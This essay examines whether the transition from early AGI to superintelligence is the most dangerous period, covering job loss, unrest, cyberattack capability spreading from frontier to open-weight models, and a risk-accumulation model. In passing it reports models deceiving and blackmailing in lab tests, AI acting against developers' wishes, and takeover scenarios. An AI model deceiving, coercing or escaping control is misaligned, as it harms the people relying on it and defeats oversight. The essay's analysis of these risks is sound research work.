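# The period between early AGI and superintelligence: unrest in poorer countries and large-scale cyberattacks

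## The claim that the years before superintelligence are the most dangerous

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work about as well as people can. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Most people who expect both also expect some time to pass between them. This transition period begins with early AGI, meaning systems that barely reach the human level.

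Some researchers think the years between early AGI and superintelligence will be the most dangerous, because AI will be able to replace workers and help people harm one another before it can produce enough wealth to make up for the harm. Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who popularised the term AGI, has made a similar argument since at least 2023. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, made a related claim in two essays published in 2026.

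The better-known fear is of superintelligence itself. Brundage (2015), reviewing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, summarised Bostrom's view that building a superintelligent system would by default probably end in catastrophe. If Bostrom is right, the danger peaks when the transition period ends, whereas Goertzel puts the peak earlier and blames people more than machines.

### Where the period starts and ends

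In Info-Tech's *Godfather of AGI on Why Big Tech Innovation Is Over*, a 2025 interview, Goertzel described AGI as the ability to generalise beyond one's training roughly as well as people do. A superintelligence would do this far better than any person. He calls both ideas informal. In Liron Shapira's *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, a 2026 podcast debate, he discussed a mathematical definition by the researchers Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg. They measure intelligence as the ability to achieve computable goals in computable environments, using a weighted average across all such environments. This measure doesn't specify a human level, and people score badly on it. Goertzel's example is that he cannot run a maze in 750 dimensions.

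According to Goertzel, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has suggested defining AGI as a system that can do 95% of human jobs. Goertzel objects that a developer might reach that threshold by training a system on each job in turn, and the system could still fail at anything new. The objection seems right as a point about minds, but it matters much less for an argument about unemployment, because workers replaced by such a system lose their jobs whether or not it generalises.

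AI also does not reach human level in every task at once, so a single start date for the period is partly a convention. The Millennium Project, a futures research group, pointed out in a submission to the United Nations that many people define AGI as human-level ability, while narrow systems already beat people at protein folding, lip reading and face recognition.

The end of the period is also unclear. For Goertzel, it ends when a superintelligence can distribute abundant material goods, which he pictures as dropping into everyone's yard. A superintelligence that had not yet built anything would not end the period for a subsistence farmer. Goertzel says the gap could last anywhere from weeks to years, but the chain of events he fears would take years.

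### Goertzel's argument, premise by premise

Goertzel has made this claim more strongly over time. *Super AGI and the Matrix*, Lanum's 2023 Fox News interview, quoted him as a "big optimist" about where AI ends up who could not see how to avoid "very unpleasant mayhem" on the way. In 2025 he told Info-Tech that the period between barely human-level AGI and superintelligence worried him more than what came after. In his 2026 debate with Shapira, he said this period carried the biggest risks of both short-term suffering and human extinction. Yet in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, a long post from the same year, he gave the subject one paragraph, about the developing world, and called it a digression.

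Only the Info-Tech interview contains the whole argument, which takes about five minutes. With detail added from the other three sources, the argument has five premises.

1. AI takes jobs before it brings abundance. Work done on a computer can go quickly. Tractors, factories and buses take longer because someone has to refit them, but Goertzel told Info-Tech that this might need only a "small integer number of years", with many copies of the AGI working out how to do it. Abundance has to wait for superintelligence. His picture of it includes a machine in every kitchen that can print whatever object the household wants. Until then people lose their wages and get nothing in exchange.

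2. Rich countries pay a basic income and poor ones cannot. A universal basic income is a regular cash payment to everyone, without conditions. Goertzel told Fox News that once AI had eliminated 30%, 50% or 70% of jobs, he could see no other choice for the developed world. His later reason was electoral: people who must choose between free money and homelessness will vote for the money. In sub-Saharan Africa, he argued, most governments are kleptocracies and could not afford the payments anyway, while rich countries have lost much of their taste for foreign aid. Poor countries would also lose the factory and mining work they now do for rich ones. What remains is subsistence farming, which feeds a family but does not pay for antibiotics or a phone bill. His examples have ranged from the Congo to the Central African Republic.

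3. Unrest and terrorism follow. This is the thinnest step. Goertzel did not predict it outright. He told Info-Tech that he saw the potential for "a lot of mess", offered a developing world that turns into a hotbed for terrorism as one of many possible thriller plots, and moved straight on. The 2023 interview has only "mayhem" and dystopian scenarios, and the 2026 post speaks of techno-thriller plots. In none of these places did he explain who would attack whom, or how a farmer without cash would come to do it.

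4. Governments crack down and race. In that plot, terrorism gives leaders in rich countries an excuse for what he called a "fascist crackdown", which he thinks some of them already have in mind. They are also competing with one another. To Shapira he described one AI under Donald Trump and another under Xi Jinping, each having to modify itself faster than its rival. No world government exists to stop this. States have not even managed to stop international credit card fraud, he told Info-Tech.

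5. Superintelligence grows up in that disorder. The early AGI that improves itself into a superintelligence does so in the middle of a geopolitical crisis, and in the service of whoever controls it. Goertzel does not say that disaster must follow. He hopes the AGI will have some of the compassion that many leaders lack.

The fifth premise, which sounds like a metaphor about childhood, has a technical argument behind it. Goertzel told Shapira that he had spent much of the previous year on the mathematics of systems that rewrite their own code. He convinced himself that a sufficiently capable system with benevolent goals would, with high probability, keep them, because it can simulate the effects of a change to its code beforehand and reject any that would damage its goals. A system at roughly human level lacks the resources to run that simulation well, and he found no proof that such a system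 would keep its goals. He also could not construct an argument that an AGI that starts out nasty will turn kind.

So the goals of an early AGI matter, and they are least secure during the years when governments are racing. His own team has encountered a small version of the problem. Its experimental agent OmegaClaw can rewrite its own code, and it sometimes disabled itself by doing so. The team now has the agent test each change on a copy first. A laboratory that fears losing a race has an obvious reason to skip that test.

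To show that the transition period is the *most* dangerous one, Goertzel also has to show that the time afterwards will be safer. His case for this relies on a view of superintelligence that many people in the field reject. He expects superintelligent systems to share their thoughts directly and cooperate, because agents that pool ideas can solve more hard problems than agents that hide them. He also thinks these systems will care about humans by default if their developers build them properly. Someone who agrees with Bostrom can accept all five premises and still expect the danger to peak after the transition.

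Shapira, who is much more pessimistic, asked Goertzel why these systems would not fight if they all live in one world, where one system's success may mean another's failure. Goertzel dismissed the picture as childish. But he granted that nobody can rationally know what a society of superintelligences would be like, and said he expected "by intuition" that a rogue AI was more likely before superintelligence than after. When Shapira asked for his probability of doom, he answered π percent, as a joke about the question. His ranking is therefore an experienced researcher's hunch rather than a calculation. The hunch also suits his work, because he leads SingularityNET, which builds AI to run on computers with no central owner, and he offers decentralisation as the answer to premise four.

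He also considers the years before AGI unsafe. He told Shapira that AI below human level could already kill everyone if someone connected faulty code to the most powerful weapons.

Goertzel stresses unrest and the human misuse of AI, while the argument about cyberattacks comes mostly from other people. He told Info-Tech that cybersecurity barely works, but in a sentence that began with biological weapons. With Shapira, he cited the hacking abilities of recent language models as a reason to rebuild the world's software so that it can be verified by mathematical proof. In his 2026 post, he gave a hacked computer as an example of harm that people can patch and a released virus as an example of harm they cannot undo. The attack he fears in that post is one by a terrorist group with a bioweapon.

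### Amodei's version

Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that humanity is entering a "rite of passage" that is "both turbulent and inevitable". The title comes from the film *Contact*, in which an astronomer wants to ask aliens how they survived their technological adolescence. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings.

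Amodei uses the term "powerful AI" rather than AGI for the level that concerns him. Such a system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can use a computer in every way a remote worker can, and can carry out tasks lasting days or weeks without supervision. Its owners can run millions of copies, separately or together, each working at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

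The system Amodei describes is well beyond early AGI and close to superintelligence. He even writes of everyone having a "superintelligent genius" in their pocket. His dangerous period therefore begins near the point where Goertzel's ends, or at least runs well past it. The two men may be warning about different years, though people often cite them as if they meant the same ones.

Amodei asks the reader to imagine being national security adviser to a major state when a country of 50 million such geniuses appears in about 2027. The adviser should worry that the new country has hostile aims of its own, that terrorists will hire its citizens, or that a dictator or a company will use it to seize power. Even a peaceful country could cause mass unemployment, and the speed of change could destabilise societies in unforeseen ways.

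Amodei's account of terrorism differs from Goertzel's. Causing mass death takes both motive and ability, and Amodei thinks few people have both. Someone with the skill to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a career and a lot to lose, while a disturbed loner who may want to do it lacks the skill. An AI that coaches the loner through each step removes that protection. This could happen without anyone becoming poorer, so Amodei's argument doesn't depend on Goertzel's third premise. He admits that people who could do terrible things often don't, and that many disturbed people may lack the patience for a project that takes months even with help. He considers this the best objection to his view but still thinks it "very flimsy protection", because even if the motive is rare, one person who has it is enough.

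Amodei worried most about biological attacks, but he gave cyberattacks more weight than Goertzel did. AI-led cyberattacks had already happened by January 2026, some of them large-scale and for state espionage, and he expected AI to become the main means of conducting such attacks. He considered them less serious than biological attacks because they are much less likely to kill people and because defenders have some hope of keeping up. He added in a footnote that if one country has the world's most powerful AI, other countries may be unable to defend themselves even in a field where attack and defence are otherwise well matched.

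Later in 2026, Amodei wrote with more urgency in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He said the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". He took this as proof that the most capable AI models could disrupt finance, critical infrastructure and national security. He thought biological risks might follow soon, and AI systems that act against their developers' wishes might come not long after. Congress can take several years to pass a law, and in that time, he wrote, AI can go from an amusing toy to the full country of geniuses. He asked for mandatory outside testing of the largest models and for the government to have the power to block those that fail, as in aircraft safety.

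Amodei and Goertzel agree most closely on jobs. Amodei predicted in 2025 that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He expects the short-term shock to be worse than in earlier waves of automation because AI is advancing faster and can do far more of what people do, including the new jobs that would normally replace the old ones. In the January essay he added that job losses and concentrated wealth may force societies to face every other danger amid "public anger and perhaps even civil unrest". Goertzel describes a broadly similar sequence, in which economic damage makes the security problems harder to handle. Amodei describes his economic proposals as ways to gain time until AI itself can help rebuild the labour market, so he too envisions a difficult period followed by a better one.

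But Amodei is thinking mainly of the United States, as he says in the second essay. He suggests funding a basic income by taxing the relevant companies or capital gains, and he expects fast growth to supply the money. That could work for a government with AI companies or large fortunes to tax. Goertzel asked who would pay in the Central African Republic, and neither essay answers that question. *Policy on the AI Exponential* briefly mentions developing countries as places that a coalition of democracies could help to share in AI's benefits. Amodei does note there that employment crises can spread across borders, and he gives this as a reason for governments to coordinate their economic support.

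Goertzel and Amodei also disagree about how dangerous the AI itself would be. Goertzel told Info-Tech that he sees no reason to expect an AGI built to be compassionate to turn suddenly on people. Amodei rejects the idea that AI will inevitably seek power, but he reports that models have deceived and blackmailed in laboratory tests, and he counts loss of control among the main dangers. He does not claim that the transition is more dangerous than what comes after it. He treats it as a test that humanity has good odds of passing if it acts decisively.

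### Whether the period has begun

In January 2026 Amodei wrote that AI models were beginning to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems. He cited an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's newest model, could do about four hours of human work with 50% reliability. By December, AI models had proved theorems that had been open for decades. They write most of the code at the major AI companies, including code used to build their successors.

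This is still not AGI by Goertzel's test. He estimates that human-level AGI will arrive in 2029, give or take a few years, and he told Shapira that it might come as early as 2027. He complains that today's language models stop learning when their developers finish training them, have a poor grasp of reality, and lack creativity. The last complaint looks weaker after a year of new theorems. The first is harder to dismiss, because most jobs require workers to learn as they go. Goertzel wrote in 2026 that the early stages of AI improving AI were visible but "we're not fully there yet". Amodei, who sets a higher bar, thought powerful AI was likely if the trend of improvement lasted "only a year or two longer".

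By these definitions, the transition period has not started as of December 2026, though someone who counts jobs or theorems could reasonably argue that it is very near. The dangers are already arriving, but in a different order from Goertzel's, which put lost jobs first and violence later. In January, Amodei still thought that AI was probably not yet displacing workers, and by then spies had already used it to break into computers.

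## How yearly risk and the length of the period combine

A period can be dangerous because something may go wrong in any year, or because of what happens when the period ends. Nick Bostrom distinguished these two kinds of risk in *Superintelligence* (2014). A state risk comes from being in a certain condition and grows the longer the world stays in it. For example, as long as several countries own nuclear weapons and no authority stands above them, each year carries some chance of nuclear war. A step risk comes from a particular transition and vanishes once the transition is complete. Bostrom compares this to crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the danger, so making the transition faster does little to reduce the risk.

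Bostrom thought creating superintelligence might be a step risk if it happened quickly. The danger would then depend on how well people had prepared, and hardly at all on whether the takeoff lasted twenty milliseconds or twenty hours.

A cyberattack on a power grid or a wave of terrorism could happen in any year between early AGI and superintelligence, so a longer period makes one more likely. The danger that a new superintelligence turns on people, or makes a dictator's rule permanent, comes from the step to superintelligence itself. People who worry mainly about attacks and unrest therefore have a reason to get through the period fast, if what follows is safer, while people who worry mainly about superintelligence have a reason to take longer.

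### A worked example

Let s be the step risk and T the length of the period in years. Let h be the hazard rate, meaning the chance per year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. The world gets through the years safely with probability exp(−hT) and through the step with probability 1 − s. It has to do both, so:

total risk = 1 − (1 − s) · exp(−hT)

At 5% a year for five years, the exponential formula gives a total risk of 22.1%. This is less than the 25% from adding up the yearly risks because a catastrophe in the fourth year, for example, only counts if there was none in the first three.

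The numbers in this table are illustrative. Nobody has measured any of them.

| Case | Step risk (s) | Hazard rate (h) | Years (T) | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 20% | 5% | 1 | 23.9% |
| Slow, with calmer years | 10% | 2% | 5 | 18.6% |
| Slow, with equally dangerous years | 10% | 5% | 5 | 29.9% |

In both slow cases, the world uses the extra four years to halve the step risk. If it also lowers the yearly risk to 2%, going slowly is the safest option in the table, but if the yearly risk stays at 5%, going slowly is the most dangerous. With these step risks and lengths, the fast and slow routes are equally safe when the yearly risk is about 2.9% on both.

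The phrase "most dangerous period" can mean the period with the highest hazard rate or the one that adds most to total risk. Suppose the transition lasts three years with a hazard rate of 5% a year, and the two centuries after it have a rate of 0.2% a year. The transition is 25 times as dangerous per year, but its total risk is only 13.9%, compared with 33% over the following two centuries for a world that survives it.

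Under either meaning, whether to hurry depends on what one more year would change. If the step risk is 20% and the hazard rate is 5% a year, an extra year lowers the total risk only if it cuts the step risk by more than about four percentage points. A year in which safety researchers make no progress only adds risk. So the most dangerous period in history could still be worth prolonging if people used the time well.

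The formula only makes sense if s and h refer to the same sort of catastrophe, but people who argue about the transition often lump a crippled payment system together with human extinction. It also treats the hazard rate as constant, which is easy to fix by using the average, since rates of 1%, 4% and 10% in successive years have the same effect as 5% in each. A more serious problem is that it treats the years and the step as independent. Goertzel's argument ends with a superintelligence developing amid disorder, which implies that trouble short of catastrophe during the period would raise s.

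### How long the period might last

In his most detailed estimate, given to Shapira, Goertzel expects a human-level AGI to become significantly superhuman within six to twelve months and "way superhuman" one or two years after that. If superintelligence means the later stage, T is between 18 months and three years. He reasons that the AGI could make its own software ten or a hundred times more efficient without new hardware, then gain as much again over a year or two by adjusting chip factories.

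He gave Info-Tech a looser range, weeks to years, which excluded decades. But later in the same interview, he said that a powerful group building AGI to serve its own interests could make things very unpleasant for "five, ten, 20 years" along the way. Twenty years is hard to reconcile with his range, unless he was also counting years before AGI.

The only reason Goertzel gave Shapira for expecting months rather than a week is that an AGI might be as wary of rewriting itself as a person would be of taking a soldering iron to their own brain. Rivals in an arms race would have to drop that caution, which is why he fears such a race. In the formula, a race makes T smaller and s larger.

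Other forecasters have predicted both longer and shorter periods. Goertzel credits the futurist Ray Kurzweil with predicting human-level AI for 2029 and the singularity, when a laptop would be more intelligent than the whole human species, for 2045. Goertzel told Kurzweil at the time that this 16-year gap was too long. *AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in 2025, has AI going from fully automating coding to superintelligence within a year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario with what had happened and found that measurable progress was running at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July 2026 they had raised the figure to about 75%. Their takeoff period starts when AI can do all coding, and AI may not be able to do everything else by then.

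### What METR found in November 2026

METR published two sets of findings in November 2026 that bear on these forecasts. One concerns the length of the tasks that AI can complete. METR describes its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives AI agents the same tasks and fits a curve to each model's success rate as the tasks get longer. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time.

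The horizon measures task difficulty, though people often misread it as the time an AI can work alone. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but it didn't have an even chance of success on every task of roughly that length. It always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people as new to the project as a freelancer would be, so an experienced employee would need less time for the same work.

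*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the time horizon of the best models doubled every four months in METR's original results. METR's earlier tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added tasks that take people far longer and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. If the time horizon kept doubling every four months from 16 hours, models would reach tasks that take a person a working year (about 2,000 hours) in about 28 months.

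Large measurement errors would change that extrapolation little. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, including tasks that no human had finished. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but with a doubling every four months this would shift the projected date of the year-long task by about five months. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

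A bigger concern is that these tasks may not resemble most work, because they have clear goals and answers that a program can check. METR also tried tasks that require judgement. In one, Newsroom America reported, models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A system could pass the 2,000-hour mark in software and still fall short of AGI. Task length is also more useful for estimating when the transition period begins than how long it lasts.

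The speed of AI research bears more directly on T, since Goertzel and *AI 2027* both predict that AI will cross the gap by improving AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on the company's internal data. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI doing research probably caused most of the acceleration, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop it from going further. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

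Doubling the rate of progress requires far more than doubling each researcher's output. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve through more computing power and better algorithms. If algorithms alone account for the speed-up, they must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of each, so researchers without extra computers have to get four to nine times as much done. Good ideas also become harder to find as people use up the easy ones, which raises Cotra's estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own gain at about twelve times.

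If the gain keeps compounding, Cotra's simplest extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year, so the whole transition period would fit inside that year. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up as large as the one they infer from METR's report.

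Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that AI may soon automate AI research, but that this would not necessarily make progress accelerate all the way to superintelligence. Davidson describes a loop in which better models supply more research labour, which produces more research, which produces better models. The recent speed-up is strong evidence that better models supply more research labour. It also rules out the view that a shortage of computers for experiments makes extra labour nearly worthless. The shortage could still slow progress later, and some algorithms may only prove useful in training runs larger than anyone can yet carry out. Davidson thinks runaway acceleration "could go either way", but expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster even without it.

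If the loop holds, T may be less than a year. If computing power limits it, a few years seems more likely, and the estimate Goertzel gave Shapira is as reasonable as any. But a short period makes his larger claim harder to defend. If the step risk is 20%, a ten-year transition needs a hazard rate of only 2.2% a year to be as dangerous as the step, while a two-year transition needs about 11%. Anyone who expects superintelligence soon after AGI and still thinks the interval is the worst part must expect a very high risk in each of those few years.

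### Whether speed makes the period safer

The formula suggests that a shorter period is safer if nothing else changes. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell developed a version of this argument in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), an economic model of technology and human extinction. In its simplest form, the hazard rate depends on a society's level of technology. If development goes twice as fast, the society spends half as long at each level, so the accumulated danger of passing through those levels halves, even though the worst ones arrive sooner. Growth also makes people richer, so an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them, survival matters more, and they spend more on safety. With good policy, the hazard rate rises at first and later falls towards zero.

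On this account, staying at a dangerous level of technology is the worst choice, since the risk keeps accumulating until something goes wrong. Aschenbrenner and Trammell allow that speed can increase the total risk if policy is bad enough, or if rapid change is itself dangerous enough. These exceptions fit the transition to superintelligence rather well, because the step risk depends on preparation and governments in a race are unlikely to set the best possible policy.

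MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, give a reason to think rapid change is dangerous in itself. They expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. Humanity's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year. By their estimate, AI models of a given ability become about ten times cheaper to run each year, and the supply of computers to run them grows about 2.5-fold, which together would let the number of AI researchers grow 25-fold each year. Once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort would grow at close to that rate.

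To show what this would be like, they replay the years 1925 to 2025 at ten times the speed. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the actual negotiations, later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, the decision would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

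When technology improves ten times faster, people still think at the same speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the effect to a century of normal length in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions also fall behind. In 2020, American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer COVID vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because they had to give at least 15 days' public notice.

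The disagreement depends on what the hazard rate measures. If danger comes from each year of having a technology, as with a stockpile of weapons on alert, halving the number of years halves the danger. If it comes from events, such as a new weapon, a crisis or a hasty decision, compressing a decade of progress into one year leaves the number of events unchanged. The yearly risk h then rises tenfold, the length T falls to a tenth, and their product hT stays the same, but people have less time to think about each decision. Cyberattacks seem to involve both kinds of danger. A hospital is exposed every day it runs old software, but each new model that finds unknown flaws is also an event, and faster progress gives defenders less time to patch before the next model arrives.

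### Whether the danger ends with the period

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, so they see the main problem as superintelligence itself rather than the interval before it. They reason that developers can't specify what goals these systems end up with, and that a far more capable system with alien goals would take the resources people need to live. In the formula, this makes s close to 1. If s is 95% and h is 5%, lengthening the transition from one year to five raises the total risk only from 95.2% to 96.1%, and a two-point cut in s would more than offset that increase. Cyberattacks and unrest would matter to Yudkowsky and Soares mostly through their effect on whether someone builds a superintelligence.

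The philosopher David Thorstad doubts the claim. Many people who worry about human extinction think humanity is passing through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a "time of perils", a dangerous period that will be followed by lasting safety. In *Existential Risk Pessimism and the Time of Perils* (2022), Thorstad showed how much depends on the assumption that lasting safety will follow.

Suppose each century is worth the same amount and carries a 20% risk of extinction. Humanity can then expect about four more centuries' worth of value, and removing this century's risk entirely adds one century's worth. If the risk is only 1% per century, the expected value rises to 99 centuries' worth, but removing this century's risk still adds just one. Now suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one. Removing this century's risk then adds 200 centuries' worth. A high risk today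 therefore makes today exceptionally important only if the risk later falls very far and stays low.

Thorstad found the arguments for such a fall weak. One of them, which Aschenbrenner had put forward in an earlier version of the growth model, is that growing wealth will buy safety. Thorstad objected that this argument fits dangers that come from consumption, such as climate change, better than dangers that come from technology, such as engineered diseases or AI.

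Thorstad counts time in centuries, while the transition to superintelligence may take a few years, so his results do not carry over directly. His challenge still applies, though. Anyone who says that risk will drop after the transition needs to explain what will lower it. Goertzel's explanation relies on cooperation among benevolent superintelligences, which he admitted was an intuition. A superintelligence able to prevent wars and stop plagues could lower the hazard rate more than economic growth has, but it would have to stay benevolent, or under the control of benevolent people, for a very long time.

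### What cannot wait for superintelligence

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a view, common among people who expect superintelligence, that everything depends on whether developers can align it, meaning make it reliably pursue what people intend. On this view, humanity permanently loses control if developers fail, and the superintelligence solves the remaining problems if they succeed. People who hold this view can treat the transition period as a short wait.

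MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that some problems will arrive before superintelligence can help with them. Their list of challenges includes new weapons of mass destruction, and a weapon that early AGI helps someone design is dangerous as soon as it exists. Mass unemployment would be another early problem if Goertzel is right about the order of events. A superintelligence that arrived three years later could still help people who had lost their incomes, but not those who had already died for lack of medicine.

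Other problems can only be solved in advance. Countries and companies might agree to share power after AGI while none of them knows who will be ahead, but the winner has much less reason to agree once the race is over. Slow institutions also need reform before events outpace them, since a government that takes years to change a law cannot wait until a crisis to begin. Both points hold even if the eventual superintelligence is entirely friendly.

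MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that an aligned superintelligence could solve some of the challenges for humanity, so not every problem belongs on this list. They also think some of this help could come sooner if developers built AI tools for negotiation and forecasting now, and if governments removed rules that make it needlessly hard for officials to use advanced AI. If that worked, it would lower the hazard rate even if the period stayed the same length.

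## How dangerous capabilities spread, and who gets them first

The yearly risk during the transition depends on how many people can use dangerous AI and how much time their targets have had to prepare. A new capability usually appears first at one company, which decides whether to sell it, restrict it or keep it to itself. Rivals then match it, and later someone publishes an open-weight model with the same capability, which anyone can download, run and alter. Eventually the capability runs on hardware that an ordinary person can afford.

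In 2026 the ability to break into software without human help went through most of this sequence in about four months. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first AI model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish on its own. Anthropic gave it only to selected defenders, through Project Glasswing, and they found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute, ranks both models' gains among the largest since the institute began testing. In June Anthropic put a more advanced model on general sale, with safeguards against misuse. In August the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3,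 an open-weight model that Fasano and colleagues found could also build complete attacks on its own.

The remaining step is for models with these capabilities to run on cheap hardware. An August 2025 finding in *Open-weight models*, by the independent research group Epoch AI, is that models small enough for a consumer graphics card reach the level of a given frontier model within a year or less. If hacking ability follows that pattern, a gaming computer will be able to run a model that hacks about as well as Mythos Preview by about April 2027. Criminals don't have to wait until then, because they can rent larger machines.

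### Why the biggest spenders arrive first

In 2017, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000. In 2021 it cost $5. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, trace such declines to two causes. The computing power that a dollar buys has doubled roughly every two years, and better algorithms have halved the computing that image recognition needs about every nine months. They write the relationship as:

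p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money spent on training, f_h converts money into computing operations, and f_a converts operations into performance, p. If both trends hold, the cost of a given result falls by a factor of about 3.6 a year, or 160 over four years. In the image example, the cost fell about 200-fold.

Pilz and colleagues derive two effects from this. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can reach it. The *performance effect* is that a given budget buys better performance each year, so whoever spends the most tends to stay ahead.

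They illustrate both with a company that spends huge sums to advance the frontier, a business with a moderate budget, and an individual. At first, none of them can train a model with "Capability X". As efficiency improves, the frontier company becomes able to do so first, then the business, then the individual. By then, the frontier company has moved well beyond X. Most new dangers should therefore appear first at a handful of companies that a government can watch, although developers sometimes learn what their own models can do only after release.

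The leader's advantage shrinks where extra performance stops being useful. Software could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, so a better digit reader is worth little. Hacking shows no sign of such a limit yet. According to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), in April Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a weakly defended company network, and by December two OpenAI models had completed one on a better defended network.

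Falling costs alone would spread a capability slowly. If it cost $100 million to train at first and the price fell 3.6-fold a year, a business with $10 million could train it after a little under two years, and an individual with $10,000 after about seven. GLM-5.3 took about four months, in which the price would have fallen by only about a third.

The cost of training did not keep others from getting the model, because Z.ai paid for it and gave the model away. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that their simple version leaves out such releases, as well as theft of the parameters and paid access through the developer's own servers. The lag of open-weight models therefore mostly reflects how far the best company willing to publish its weights is behind the leader. A single well-funded company that publishes its weights can remove years of protection that high training costs would otherwise have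 provided.

### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), argued that trying to permanently stop dangerous AI capabilities from spreading would fail. She was responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had proposed keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building in safeguards.

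Toner distinguishes policies that target the frontier from policies that target a fixed capability. A government that wants to know who is building the most advanced AI can watch a few large data centres. If it wants to keep a particular ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, from people who would misuse it, it has to watch more people every year as the ability gets cheaper. Toner asks readers to imagine that a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and eventually have to investigate anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

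Toner proposes treating the time between a dangerous capability's first appearance and its wide availability as an adaptation buffer. During the buffer, people know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. They can use the best AI models to find and fix weaknesses, but much of the preparation needs no AI, such as warning the operators of critical infrastructure, helping them change their practices, and planning how an economy would recover from a large attack. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, had already called for work that reduces the harm from a given capability at a given level of spread. Toner's proposal adds a deadline for this work, which is when the capability becomes widely available.

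Developers can give defenders more time to prepare by delaying wide access to a capability, as they do when they keep new models private for some months. Evaluators can also give defenders more time by spotting the capability sooner. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and its British counterpart tried this with the Chinese model Kimi K3. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, about a week before the expected release of the model's weights, which was too little time for defenders to fix much.

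Toner does not promise that her approach will work. She writes that she doesn't "particularly like our chances" if several new threats arrive within a few years, together with economic disruption and geopolitical turmoil. This scenario is close to the transition Goertzel describes. She also worries that someone may discover a technique that suddenly makes published models much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer.

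### How far behind open-weight models are

UK AISI has the most direct measurement for hacking. It gave open and closed models the same tests, then matched each open model to the older closed model that performed most like it. One set of tests had 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level, with five attempts at each. The other used simulated networks, including one where a complete attack takes 32 steps, or about 20 hours of work for a human expert.

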